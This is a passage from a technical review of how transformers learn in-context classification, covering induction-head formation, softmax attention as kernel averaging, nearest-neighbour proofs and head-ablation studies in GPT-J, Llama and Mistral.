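| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.95 |

Neither step lowers the loss much without the other, so both develop slowly at first. Once both have begun to form, each makes the other more useful, and attention shifts quickly.

The network must also learn to turn a copied label into an answer, and the slow phase seems to prepare it for this. When every prompt contained all the possible labels, guessing among them no longer improved accuracy, and the slow phase disappeared. Only two of six runs of the simplified model then learned to match, and the full network also learned unreliably. The jump still occurred when the query was prevented from favouring labels in general. The slow phase therefore probably helps by teaching the network to use copied labels rather than to attend to labels.

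Transformers also learn a simple strategy first in other tasks. According to Nichani and colleagues, the transformers in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) first predicted tokens from their overall frequency in the sequence, and only later from the preceding token.

### Three parts that depend on each other

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested how these steps depend on each other by intervening during training. Each prompt showed two labelled handwritten characters, followed by a query from the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random between prompts, so the model could not memorise them.

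A two-layer model with eight heads per layer first reached about 50% accuracy by guessing between the two labels in the prompt. Its accuracy then jumped to 99.99%, and it also worked well on classes it had never seen. At that point, heads in the second layer began to attend more to the right label token than to the wrong one.

To find the cause of the delay, Singh and colleagues held parts of the computation in their finished form throughout training and let the model learn the rest. They identified three parts:

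- copying each input to the label token after it;
- matching the query to the copied inputs;
- copying the matching label to the output.

With the other two parts in place, the model learned the remaining one smoothly and much faster than it learned the whole circuit. The plateau and jump seem to arise because all three parts have to develop together.

This separation also explains why different data cause different delays. More classes made matching harder to learn but had little effect on copying labels. Copying was slower to learn when there were more labels, which did not affect matching. Huang and colleagues fixed the value matrix, which removed a part of the problem that can take a long time to learn. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer prompts also delay induction heads.

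The trained model had more matching heads than it needed. Its strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did all the others together without it. Removing one head at a time would therefore make most of them seem unimportant. When trained from the start with only one second-layer head, the model still learned the task, but more slowly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models with MLPs.

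### When the model can memorise labels instead

Most of these experiments changed the labels from prompt to prompt, which forced the model to use the examples. In ordinary text, many associations stay the same, so a model can often store the answer in its weights.

Reddy varied how useful the examples were and found that whether the network learned in context or memorised labels depended on the training data. A large number of classes, more variation within each class and several examples of the query's class all favoured in-context learning. If each class had a fixed label and some training prompts contained no matching example, the network always eventually memorised the labels. When a few classes were very common and many were rare, as with words in natural language, it learned both strategies, memorising the labels of common classes and using the prompt for the others.

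Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, examine why networks switch sharply from memorisation to in-context learning as training tasks become more diverse. They attribute the switch to differences in how quickly a network learns the two strategies, rather than to the network running out of capacity to memorise.

Matching can also disappear after it has formed. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave each of 12,800 classes of handwritten characters a fixed label. Every training prompt contained an example of the query's class, so the model could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. To see which it did, they swapped the two labels in a prompt and checked whether the answer followed the prompt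 or the training labels.

Early in training, the model followed the prompt. Later it returned to the label from training, even though the prompt paired that label with the other character. But it hardly ever produced the right label if the prompt didn't contain it. In its final strategy, the model used its memorized pairing of classes and labels to find the right label in the prompt and copy it. When the prompt showed the right label next to an unrelated character, accuracy was 98.7%.

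During this transition, heads in the first layer stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current token instead. The label tokens then no longer carried information about the inputs before them. The second-layer heads barely changed, but they now matched the query to the label's identity.

High attention on the matching example does not by itself show that a head is matching examples. In an ordinary training prompt, the label the model remembers for the query stands next to the matching example, so a head that only recognises that label can attend to the same place. Moving the label to a different input separates the two strategies, since the head is recognising the label if attention stays on it and matching examples if attention follows the input.

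Although the two strategies compete, Singh and colleagues found that they also help each other form. On these 12,800 classes, a model had difficulty learning when the labels were random and only in-context learning could work. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a model that had already switched to remembered labels. Both strategies need heads that copy a label from the prompt, and training on fixed labels also encourages these heads to form. However, a model that had fully learned the memory-based strategy did not later develop in-context learning.

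In-context learning did not fade in Reddy's simulations, which used a smaller network. Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise a finite training set. In-context learning also persisted when Singh and colleagues made the matching example identical to the query, instead of another drawing of the same character. The same change prevented any sign of decline in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs.

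An exact copy of the query in the prompt preserved matching in these experiments, but sentence prompts rarely contain one. However, remembered labels don't help with "foo" and "bar", so training on ordinary text must have left the Qwen3 models that Gao and Gao studied with some way to get the pairing from the prompt.

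## What averaging can predict when no example matches exactly

The proofs that attention concentrates on matching examples assume that the prompt contains inputs with the feature that determines the query's label. When inputs vary continuously, the prompt may contain only examples that are close to the query. A head can then average the labels of nearby examples, and the quality of its answer depends on how widely it spreads its attention. If the labels are numerical, a single average also cannot fall outside the range of the labels shown.

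### Narrow and wide windows

The attention window is the region around the query in which examples get substantial weight. A wider window averages more labels, which removes more of their noise but also makes the prediction flatter than the function itself.

Suppose the labels are |x| plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 examples are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The query is 0, so the right answer is 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume attention gives equal weight to every example within a distance r of the query and no weight to the rest. The average of |x| in this window is r/2, which is the bias of the prediction. The prediction's variance due to noise is 0.25 divided by the number of examples in the window.

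| Window radius r | Examples used | Squared bias | Noise variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.17 | 17 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

With n examples, slope L and noise variance σ², the error is L²r²/4 + σ²/(nr), and the best radius is

r = (2σ² / nL²)^(1/3)

The best window is therefore narrower when the function is steeper, the labels are less noisy or the prompt is longer. If the function here were four times as steep, the best radius would fall from 0.17 to 0.07.

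### How training sets the window

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues showed in *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) that the best softmax head follows the same pattern. Each prompt contains examples of a new function, and the functions share only a noise level and a maximum steepness L, known as the Lipschitz constant. The head gives example i a score of xᵢᵀMx_query and averages the labels, weighted by the softmax of these scores.

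For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the best matrix M is a number w times the identity. The weights then form a Gaussian kernel of width 1/√w, so a larger w means a narrower window. For functions made of two slopes that meet at a bend, the theorem states that

c₁Λ^(1/(d+2)) ≤ |w| ≤ c₂Λ^(2/(d+2)), with Λ = nL²/σ²

where d is the number of input dimensions and c₁ and c₂ depend only on d. For straight-line functions the exponents are slightly different. With d = 5, making the functions ten times as steep multiplies Λ by 100, the lower bound by 1.9 and the upper bound by 3.7. If w grew in step with one of these bounds, the window would shrink by about 30% or 50%.

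The theorem describes the weights with the lowest loss but doesn't prove that training finds them. In experiments with d = 5, M did become larger when the training functions were steeper. It grew more slowly when the labels were noisier, and faster when there were more examples. The effect of steepness also appeared with cosine functions and with unevenly spread inputs.

The adaptation of attention to the functions that Collins and colleagues describe happens during training. Afterwards, the head uses the same w for every prompt. In one test on cosine functions with L = 1, a head trained on straight-line functions with L = 1 did well, while heads trained on cosine functions with L = 0.1 or L = 10 did badly, so matching the steepness in training mattered more than matching the shape.

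Linear attention can't set a window because its weights are proportional to the scores, so enlarging M multiplies every weight by the same factor. Collins and colleagues proved that, for functions with a bend, linear attention's error stays at least of order L² however many examples the prompt contains.

### Directions that do not affect the label

Averaging needs examples close to the query, and these become scarce as the number of dimensions grows. Shen and colleagues give the rate for functions of limited steepness. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error falls as

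n^(−2/(d+2))

where d counts only the dimensions along which the inputs actually vary. Halving the error takes about four times as many examples when d = 2, and 64 times as many when d = 10. They proved that a five-layer transformer can reach this rate, which is close to the best possible for any method, if it trains on enough tasks.

They also trained transformers on functions defined on an ordinary sphere and compared the last layer's attention with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 with four examples and 0.67 with 32. These correlations only modestly support the kernel view, since any weights that fall with distance would correlate with a Gaussian.

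A model can do much better if only a few directions affect the label and it learns to ignore the others. Collins and colleagues studied linear functions that depend on k of the d input directions. If the columns of a matrix B are the relevant directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the best M is

M = cBBᵀ

for some positive number c. The head then compares inputs only along the relevant directions, even if the inputs differ far more along the rest. The proof covers noiseless labels or prompts of just two examples, and it limits how large M can be.

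In experiments with ten input dimensions, two of them relevant, trained softmax attention heads recovered the right directions for linear, quadratic and cosine functions, while linear attention learned no useful structure.

### Copying the nearest label

If the labels of neighbouring inputs are unrelated, averaging only mixes in irrelevant labels, so the best window contains a single example. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that gradient descent can train a softmax head to copy the label of the nearest example. Their inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1, and the labels are randomly +1 or −1.

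Training changes only two numbers in this model, ξ₁ and ξ₂. The score of example i is ξ₁(xᵢ · x_query), and the score of the query's own token, which has no label to copy, is ξ₁ − ξ₂. The proof shows that ξ₁ and ξ₂ − ξ₁ both grow without limit, so almost all the attention ends up on the nearest example and the loss approaches zero.

This takes a long time, because ξ₁ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and must be large to favor the nearest example when another is almost as close. If one example lies at an angle of 20° from the query and another at 30°, their dot products with the query are 0.94 and 0.87, so with ξ₁ = 10 the nearer example gets only about twice the weight of the other. To give it 99 times the weight, ξ₁ must reach about 62. A ξ₁ of 4.6 would be enough if the nearer example matched the query exactly and the other were at a right angle to it.

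The proof assumes a large initial ξ₂, which keeps attention off the query's own token. In experiments, random starting weights also worked, with 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions. However, Li and colleagues used the nearest example's label as the right answer in training. They therefore showed that a head can learn this rule when trained on it, but not that the rule would emerge from predicting text.

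It is easier for softmax attention to copy one neighbour's label than to take an equal vote among several. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that if K is odd and at least 3, and the prompt has at least K + 2 examples, no single softmax layer can always return the majority label of the K nearest examples in one pass. For any fixed weights, some prompt produces the wrong answer, even if all prompts have clearly separated distances.

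Suppose four examples, from nearest to farthest, have the labels −1, +1, +1 and −1, and their scores fall in equal steps. Softmax then gives them weights proportional to 1, r, r² and r³, for some r between 0 and 1. Two of the three nearest labels are +1, but the weighted vote always gives −1, because 1 + r³ is greater than r + r² for every such r.

The same layer can take the equal vote if it generates intermediate tokens and reads them back. At each step, it attends to the nearest unused example, adds its label to a running total and records its position. At later steps, this record lowers the example's score below those of all unused examples. After K steps, the sign of the total gives the majority label. Wu and Cao proved that gradient descent can learn this procedure starting from weights of zero, although they trained the model only on the first step.

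### Answers outside the range of the labels

Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so a softmax average always satisfies

min yᵢ ≤ Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ ≤ max yᵢ

Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, the answer is 6 if the rule is to double the input. A head that scores each example by the product of its input and the query gives scores of 3 and 6, weights of 0.05 and 0.95, and a prediction of 3.9. A sharper softmax could bring the prediction closer to 4, but never above it.

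One gradient step from zero, with a learning rate of 0.4, gives the right answer:

(0.4/2) × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6

It multiplies the labels by 0.6 and 1.2, which sum to 1.8, so the result is not an average.

A head's output matrix can scale the average, but only by the same factor for every query. A factor of 1.54 would turn 3.9 into 6, but for the query 1.5, the same head would predict 5.6 instead of 3.

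Averaging can also be inaccurate when the answer is within the range of the example labels. In the middle of the data, errors from examples on either side of the query tend to cancel. Near the edge, most of the neighbours are on one side, and *Local Linear Attention* (2025) shows that this leaves an error proportional to the function's slope and the window's width. The paper proposes a form of attention between linear and softmax attention to deal with this problem.

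Long prompts can remove the limit set by the range of the example labels if the inputs keep spreading out. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves that with Gaussian inputs and infinitely many examples, a softmax head and a linear-attention head can make the same predictions. Weighting Gaussian inputs by exp(a · x) shifts their mean by Σa, where Σ is their covariance matrix. If a is proportional to the query, the shift is linear in the query. An unlimited Gaussian sample contains labels of any size, so no answer lies outside their range. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the comparison to training on linear regression with finite prompts.

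The range limit is a serious objection to a single-head vote on numerical tasks, but it hardly affects classification, where the right label only needs to get the largest share of the vote.

### Two heads with opposite signs

Two softmax heads can get past the limit together if the model subtracts one average from the other. Let sᵢ = xᵢ · x_query, and let one head use the scores γsᵢ and the other −γsᵢ, where γ is small. Since exp(γsᵢ) is then close to 1 + γsᵢ, the weights of the two heads on example i are approximately

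(1/N)(1 + γ(sᵢ − s̄)) and (1/N)(1 − γ(sᵢ − s̄))

where N is the number of examples and s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. Subtracting cancels the constant part. If the model multiplies the difference by μ, its prediction is

ŷ ≈ (2μγ/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄) · x_query

where x̄ is the average input. This is one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 2μγ, on inputs centred by subtracting their average.

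Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, γ = 0.1, and μ = 20. The head with positive scores gives an average of 3.149, and the other gives 2.851. Both averages lie between the labels 2 and 4, but multiplying their difference by μ gives 5.96, close to the right answer of 6.

This pair can't represent every linear rule. Its combined weights sum to zero, so adding 10 to both labels leaves the prediction at about 6, but the right answer becomes 16.

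He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* that ordinary training produces such pairs. They trained a single softmax layer from random weights on prompts of 40 noisy examples with five-dimensional inputs. Each prompt used a new linear rule through the origin. Every head ended up with scores proportional to xᵢ · x_query and an output proportional to the average label.

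With two heads, the score multipliers were about 0.13 and −0.13, and the output multipliers about 3.5 and −3.5. The resulting learning rate, 2 × 0.127 × 3.50, is 0.89. Their theory gives the best rate as

η = 1 / (1 + (1 + σ²)d/N)

which is 0.88 for the noise variance of 0.1 that they used. This is a close match, given that nothing in the architecture requires the heads to have opposite signs.

Adding heads beyond two hardly changed the predictions. In a model with four heads, one had positive scores, two had negative scores and one had almost no effect. All the models with at least two heads were more accurate than the single-head model, and their errors were close to those of a gradient step. The best possible predictor for this task was somewhat more accurate.

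The single head learned a score multiplier of 0.52 and an output multiplier of 1.42, so it used a narrower window and scaled up the average. Attention was much flatter in the two-head model. The dot product of two random inputs has a standard deviation of about 2.2 in this task. In the head with positive scores, an example whose dot product with the query is one standard deviation above average gets only about a third more weight than an average example. The other head gives more weight to the examples least like the query, and the model subtracts their labels.

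Normalisation also helps softmax with longer prompts. He et al. tested the models on prompts of up to 100 examples, and the softmax models' error kept falling. Linear attention's error rose beyond 40 examples because its output is a sum scaled for the prompt length used in training, so doubling the number of examples roughly doubles the prediction.

Given these results, the range limit is a weak argument against the aggregation account in general. Each head still computes a kernel average of the labels, as that account proposes, and the difference between the heads' outputs is a gradient step.

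### An explicit vote in models for tables

Models for tables allow a direct test of how much accuracy is lost by predicting with a plain average. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) modified TabICL, a transformer that labels new rows of a table from labelled ones. TabICL normally uses an MLP to make the prediction from the new row's embedding. Their version, KernelICL, replaces the MLP with a kernel vote over the labelled rows, based on their embeddings.

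They processed the labelled rows a second time as queries, so that identical rows would get identical embeddings, and then fine-tuned the model on synthetic tables. For a fair comparison, they also fine-tuned a version with an MLP at the end. The test covered 55 two-class datasets.

Miftachov and colleagues measure how widely a prediction spreads its weights using exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ), which equals 5 when five rows share the weight equally. The last column gives this number as a proportion of all labelled rows, averaged over the datasets.

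| Final step | Accuracy | Effective share of rows used |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 82.91% | not applicable |
| Dot-product kernel, tuned width | 82.88% | 28.8% |
| Gaussian kernel, tuned width | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, tuned number | 82.79% | 11.9% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.28% | 0.28% |

The explicit average lowers accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points when the window is tuned to each dataset, but the most accurate windows are wide. In a table of 1,000 labelled rows, a window covering 28.6% of them contains 286 rows, too many for a person to check. Using only five neighbours makes inspection easy but lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

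The learned embeddings matter more than the choice of kernel. When both methods used about the same share of rows, nearest neighbours in the learned space were about 5 points more accurate than those in the original columns. On a diabetes dataset, the learned neighbours were especially similar in glucose level and body mass index, two major risk factors, and less similar in skin thickness. With five neighbours, accuracy on 154 test patients was 75.3%, against 68.8% for the ordinary method.

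The high accuracy shows that a weighted average is enough for the last step, but the earlier layers may already have mostly determined the prediction. They receive the labels and let the new row attend to the labelled rows before the kernel compares them. The new row's embedding could therefore already contain a predicted class, and the final vote would then mainly collect the labels of rows from that class.

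## Where attention goes in pretrained language models and whether it matters

KernelICL ends with an explicit vote over labels, but an ordinary language model has no such step. If a vote happens, it must be somewhere among the model's hundreds or thousands of attention heads. Researchers have looked for one by recording attention weights, and by blocking attention or removing heads to see whether the answers change.

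### Attention to labels in GPT-J

Han and colleagues examined the 448 attention heads of GPT-J on film-review sentences labeled by sentiment. They recorded the attention from the final position, where the model predicts the label. Much of it went to the last few tokens of the query, especially in the first three layers, and to the first few tokens of the prompt, which serve as attention sinks. Within the examples, attention was concentrated on the label tokens.

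They then used each head's attention weights to predict a label. For each example, they took the largest attention weight on any of its tokens. They added these weights up by label, and the label with the highest total was the head's prediction. The predictions of the best head, in layer 17, matched GPT-J's on 89.2% of the queries and were correct on 86.4%. The paper's text gives GPT-J's own accuracy as 89.6%, but its tables have lower figures for the same dataset, with 86.4% agreement and 80.5% accuracy for GPT-J.

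The best head's agreement with GPT-J is high partly because it was selected from 448 heads. Chance alone can't explain the result, because if every head picked labels at random, the best one would agree with GPT-J on about 55% of the 872 sentences in this validation set. But real heads have consistent biases, such as favouring one label or the latest example, and the search selects a head whose bias happens to match the model's answers. A single head chosen for its average over six datasets did worse than heads chosen for each dataset separately. On a second set of film reviews, it agreed with GPT-J 71.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the head chosen for that set.

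A fairer test would choose the best head using half of the queries and measure its agreement with GPT-J on the other half. It would also repeat the search after shuffling each head's weights among the examples in a prompt. Shuffling keeps the number of examples per label and the sharpness of the head's attention, but assigns the weights to examples at random. If the best head after shuffling agreed with GPT-J almost as often, the agreement would have little to do with which examples resemble the query.

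Agreement can also be high simply because the model gives most inputs the same label. On a dataset of hateful posts, GPT-J was right only 53.9% of the time, yet the best head matched 76.8% of its answers. If GPT-J labelled three quarters of the posts "not hateful", a rule that always gave this label would match its answers about as often as the head did.

The results for MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, are hard to believe. In the tables, GPT-J has an accuracy of 38.3%, the best head has 97.4%, and the two agree on 62.8% of queries. A head that was right on 97.4% of queries could agree with GPT-J on at most 40.9%, so these figures must come from different heads or contain an error.

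Heads that agreed with GPT-J also tended to give more weight to examples that GPT-J would continue in a similar way to the query, though the correlations were not high. This is some evidence that these heads attend by similarity. But even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the vote produces the answer because, as with KernelICL, earlier layers may already have determined it.

### A census of attention in ordinary prose

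In ordinary text, only a small share of attention goes to anything like a matching example. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, which Oskin defines broadly to include the first 64 tokens, line breaks and any token that takes more than 5% of the attention. The rest was distributed as follows:

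| Where the attention went | Share outside the sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Function words further back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and similar | 5.8% |
| The token after an earlier match (induction) | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |

The last two rows add up to 5.9% of the attention outside the sinks, or about 2.4% of the total.

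These attention shares are a poor guide to importance. In the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than removing the head. The sinks supply almost no content, but a few heads in the middle and later layers, which copy from earlier occurrences of the current word, carried useful information. A simple forecast of Mistral's next token improved when it copied the word that followed the occurrence these heads attended to. Rules that chose the occurrence from the text alone gave only slightly more than half that improvement.

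A novel contains no labelled examples, so the shares would be different in a prompt like those of Han and colleagues. But the census shows that an average over all heads can easily hide the few that matter. It also shows that most heads do several things at once, so calling one an "induction head" describes only part of what it does. Oskin distinguished twelve kinds of attention, and in the median head the largest kind made up only 23% of the attention outside the sinks.

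### Whether attention weights explain an answer

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against using attention weights to explain a model's predictions. In text classifiers that predate large language models, they found that the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when the word was deleted. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that gave nearly the same prediction. They found such weights, so the original weights could not be the only possible explanation of the prediction.

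Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search set the weights directly instead of having the network compute them, so a trained network might never produce the alternative weights.

Ablation and patching answer the objection more directly, because they measure how an intervention changes the model's output. But they answer it only for the connections that researchers test, so the objection still applies to Han and colleagues' result, which involves no intervention.

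### Blocking attention to and from the labels

In the aggregation account, information travels from an example's input to its label token, and from there to the final position. Wang and colleagues, in *Label Words are Anchors*, tested the first step in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used one example per label and four datasets, covering film reviews, question types, news topics and emotions in dialogue. To block this step, they zeroed the attention from each label token to all earlier tokens.

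Cutting label tokens off from the text before them in the first five layers changed the models' answers substantially. Doing so in the last five layers had almost no effect, and the same was true of cutting off randomly chosen non-label tokens. The label tokens therefore collect information from the preceding text in the early layers, and the models' answers depend on that information.

The evidence from GPT2-XL and GPT-J for the second part of the route is mostly correlational. In later layers, the labels that received more attention from the final position were more likely to be the model's answer. The area under the ROC curve for this relation was close to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues did not test whether blocking this attention changes the answer.

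"Label Words Are Anchors" tested how much information the label tokens contain by removing the examples from the prompt and supplying only the stored activations of the label tokens and of formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". GPT-J's average accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 56.8% for the full prompt. When the model received the same labels and formatting as plain text, accuracy was only 40.8%, so the activations must contain information from the missing sentences. Other tokens contain some of this information too, since accuracy reached 52.3% with activations from the best of 20 random selections of non-label tokens, again with the formatting.

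Wang and colleagues also used four extra labelled examples per class to learn a multiplier for each head's attention to each label. This raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. Attention on the labels can therefore change the answer. However, each multiplier is the same for every query, so the improvement may come from correcting a preference for certain labels rather than from matching the query to the examples better.

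Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, cut both parts of the route. They divide the process into three steps:

1. The model encodes each input at the token just before its label, which is often a colon.
2. It merges this encoding into the label token.
3. At the final position, it retrieves the labels whose encodings resemble the query.

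Good evidence supports the first step. In Llama 3 70B, a simple classifier that assigned each input to the class with the nearest average activation at layer 34 of 80 was right 84.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 66.2% of the time. This suggests that the model had largely separated the classes by layer 34 and that its errors came mostly from matching those classes to labels.

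To test the steps causally, Cho and colleagues removed the corresponding attention connections in every layer of Llama 3 8B, with four examples in the prompt. The intact model averaged 68.6% accuracy across six datasets.

| Connections removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Change after removing as many random connections |
|---|---|---|
| Example text to the token before its label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
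| Query text to the final position | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Token before the label to the label | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the final position | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Removing the examples lowered accuracy by 17.9 points. Blocking the final position's attention to the labels lowered it by 10.2 points, or 57% of the benefit from the examples. The two drops should have been about equal if everything the model learned from the examples reached the answer through that attention. The connections from labels matter, but Cho and colleagues' description of their circuit as dominant is too strong.

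The first row of the table is harder to interpret because blocking the example text left accuracy at 38.0%, well below the 50.7% the model achieved with no examples. The intervention must therefore have pushed the model toward wrong answers as well as removing information.

The merging step had a surprisingly small effect. One reason may be that label tokens can attend to the input directly rather than through the colon. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) found in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* that this direct connection was largely sufficient in Gemma-2 2B, although their prompts used a different format.

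Bakalova and colleagues also tested whether the whole route alone is enough, a stricter test than whether the model uses it. They kept the connections from each input to its label, from the labels to the final position, and from the query to the final position. For all other connections between different parts of the prompt, they replaced the keys and values with those from a prompt of random words. The model retained at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks (copying words, forming the past tense and naming an athlete's sport), but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities.

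Most of the missing accuracy returned when later examples could also draw on earlier ones. Given ten examples, the model then recovered at least 90% of its accuracy on all five tasks. A vote in which each example contributes its label independently would not need these connections between examples.

The model also seemed to use the labels to identify the task, rather than as votes for an answer. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information from the labels with information from other examples of the same task, the model still answered correctly. It mostly failed when the replacement examples broke the relation between input and output. We would expect this when the right answer appears nowhere in the examples, so the result doesn't settle how models choose between labels when the right answer is among them.

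### Query and key matrices as a measure of similarity

If the final position retrieves matching labels, some heads must compare the query with the examples. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, argue that a head's query and key matrices together form a learned measure of similarity. Leaving out the division by √d, the score of position j is

sⱼ = (W_Q x) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

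where x and xⱼ are the residual streams at the final position and at position j. The product W_Qᵀ W_K determines which features count towards a match, like the matrix M in Collins and colleagues' model.

An example from GPT2-large shows what such a head might compare. The prompt was "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:", and the model answered "foo". Yu and Ananiadou matched one head's key and value vectors to the vocabulary words they most resembled. At the first "bar", the value resembled "BAR" and "Bars", while the key resembled "kisses", "love" and "happiness". At the last "foo", the key resembled "three", "twelve" and "sixteen", among other words. The keys thus reflected the inputs and the values reflected the labels, as the aggregation account requires.

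They then studied sentence classification in Llama-7B and GPT-J, again with the labels "foo" and "bar". In each model they found six heads that promoted "foo" and six that promoted "bar", and they removed one group at a time by setting its parameters to zero.

| Model and correct label | Intact | "Foo" heads removed | "Bar" heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, "foo" | 86.0% | about 0% | 99.3% |
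| Llama-7B, "bar" | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J, "foo" | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J, "bar" | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

The abstract reports that accuracy fell from 87.6% to 24.4%, but that average includes only the cases where the removed heads promoted the correct label. In the other cases, accuracy rose. Without its "foo" heads, Llama-7B answered "bar" to almost every query, which gives about 50% accuracy across both kinds of prompt. The experiment is strong evidence that a few heads carry each label to the output, but weaker evidence that they find the matching examples, because removing heads that always promoted "foo" would have a similar effect.

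The two groups of heads seem to work differently in Llama-7B. The "foo" heads put 0.74 of their attention on "foo" tokens when "foo" was correct and about 0.58 when it was wrong, so they seem to respond largely to the word itself. The "bar" heads put about 0.37 on the correct label and 0.20 on the other, whichever label was correct, so their attention followed the matching examples.

But the matching examples were always the last two of the four, so a head that attended more to recent labels would show the same pattern. Llama-7B's accuracy on these prompts also varied greatly with the order of the examples, with a standard deviation of 22 to 42 percentage points across four arrangements, depending on the dataset. To separate similarity from recency, the matching examples would have to appear equally often in every position.

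### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ranked the attention heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching on repeated random tokens. They replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages and compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing random heads in the same layers.

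Some of their tasks used invented labels for abstract patterns. In one, the model had to recognise four letters that repeat a pair, such as "X H X H". In another, it had to tell a fruit followed by an animal, such as "grape shark", from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The results for Llama-3-8B include:

| Task | Intact | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
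| Letter pairs, 10 examples | 91.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | 99.4% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

In the two-label version, Crosbie and Shutova excluded examples that shared a word with the query from the prompt. Matching identical fruits or animals therefore couldn't help, and the result supports the idea that some induction heads also match categories.

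They also kept the heads but blocked only the attention characteristic of induction, from each token to tokens that had followed similar ones. In Llama-3-8B, this hurt performance about as much as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it usually hurt more. However, every label in these prompts follows a colon, so the block kept the final colon from attending to any label, not just the matching ones. The heads evidently need access to the labels, but the experiment can't show that they select among them.

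Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with the heads that supply function vectors, compact task descriptions that can make a model do a task without examples. Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in seven models none did. But the top function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores.

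This overlap makes a simple ablation misleading, because removing induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, but when removing one type they kept any heads in the top 2% of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still substantially reduced accuracy with ten examples, and the difference between the two types grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either type had about the same effect.

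Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this overlap, so part of the damage they found may come from heads that serve both functions. The studies also used different tasks. Yin and Steinhardt took most of theirs from Todd and colleagues' collection, which includes open-ended tasks such as antonyms and translation. Copying a label can't solve such tasks, but it could still matter when the labels are invented.

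The way heads were selected also made the comparison uneven. Function-vector scores are based on how much a head improves answers to few-shot prompts, while induction scores are based on its attention to random tokens. It is therefore less surprising that removing heads with high function-vector scores damages few-shot answers, even though Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selection and testing.

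Function-vector heads may also develop from induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps the function-vector mechanism form. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training.

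### What each measure counts

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring in-context learning in different ways. Yin and Steinhardt also used the measure of Olsson and colleagues, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On this measure, the ranking reversed in models above 345 million parameters, and removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as models grew. Induction heads can therefore be important for predicting repeated names and phrases while contributing little to accuracy on antonyms.

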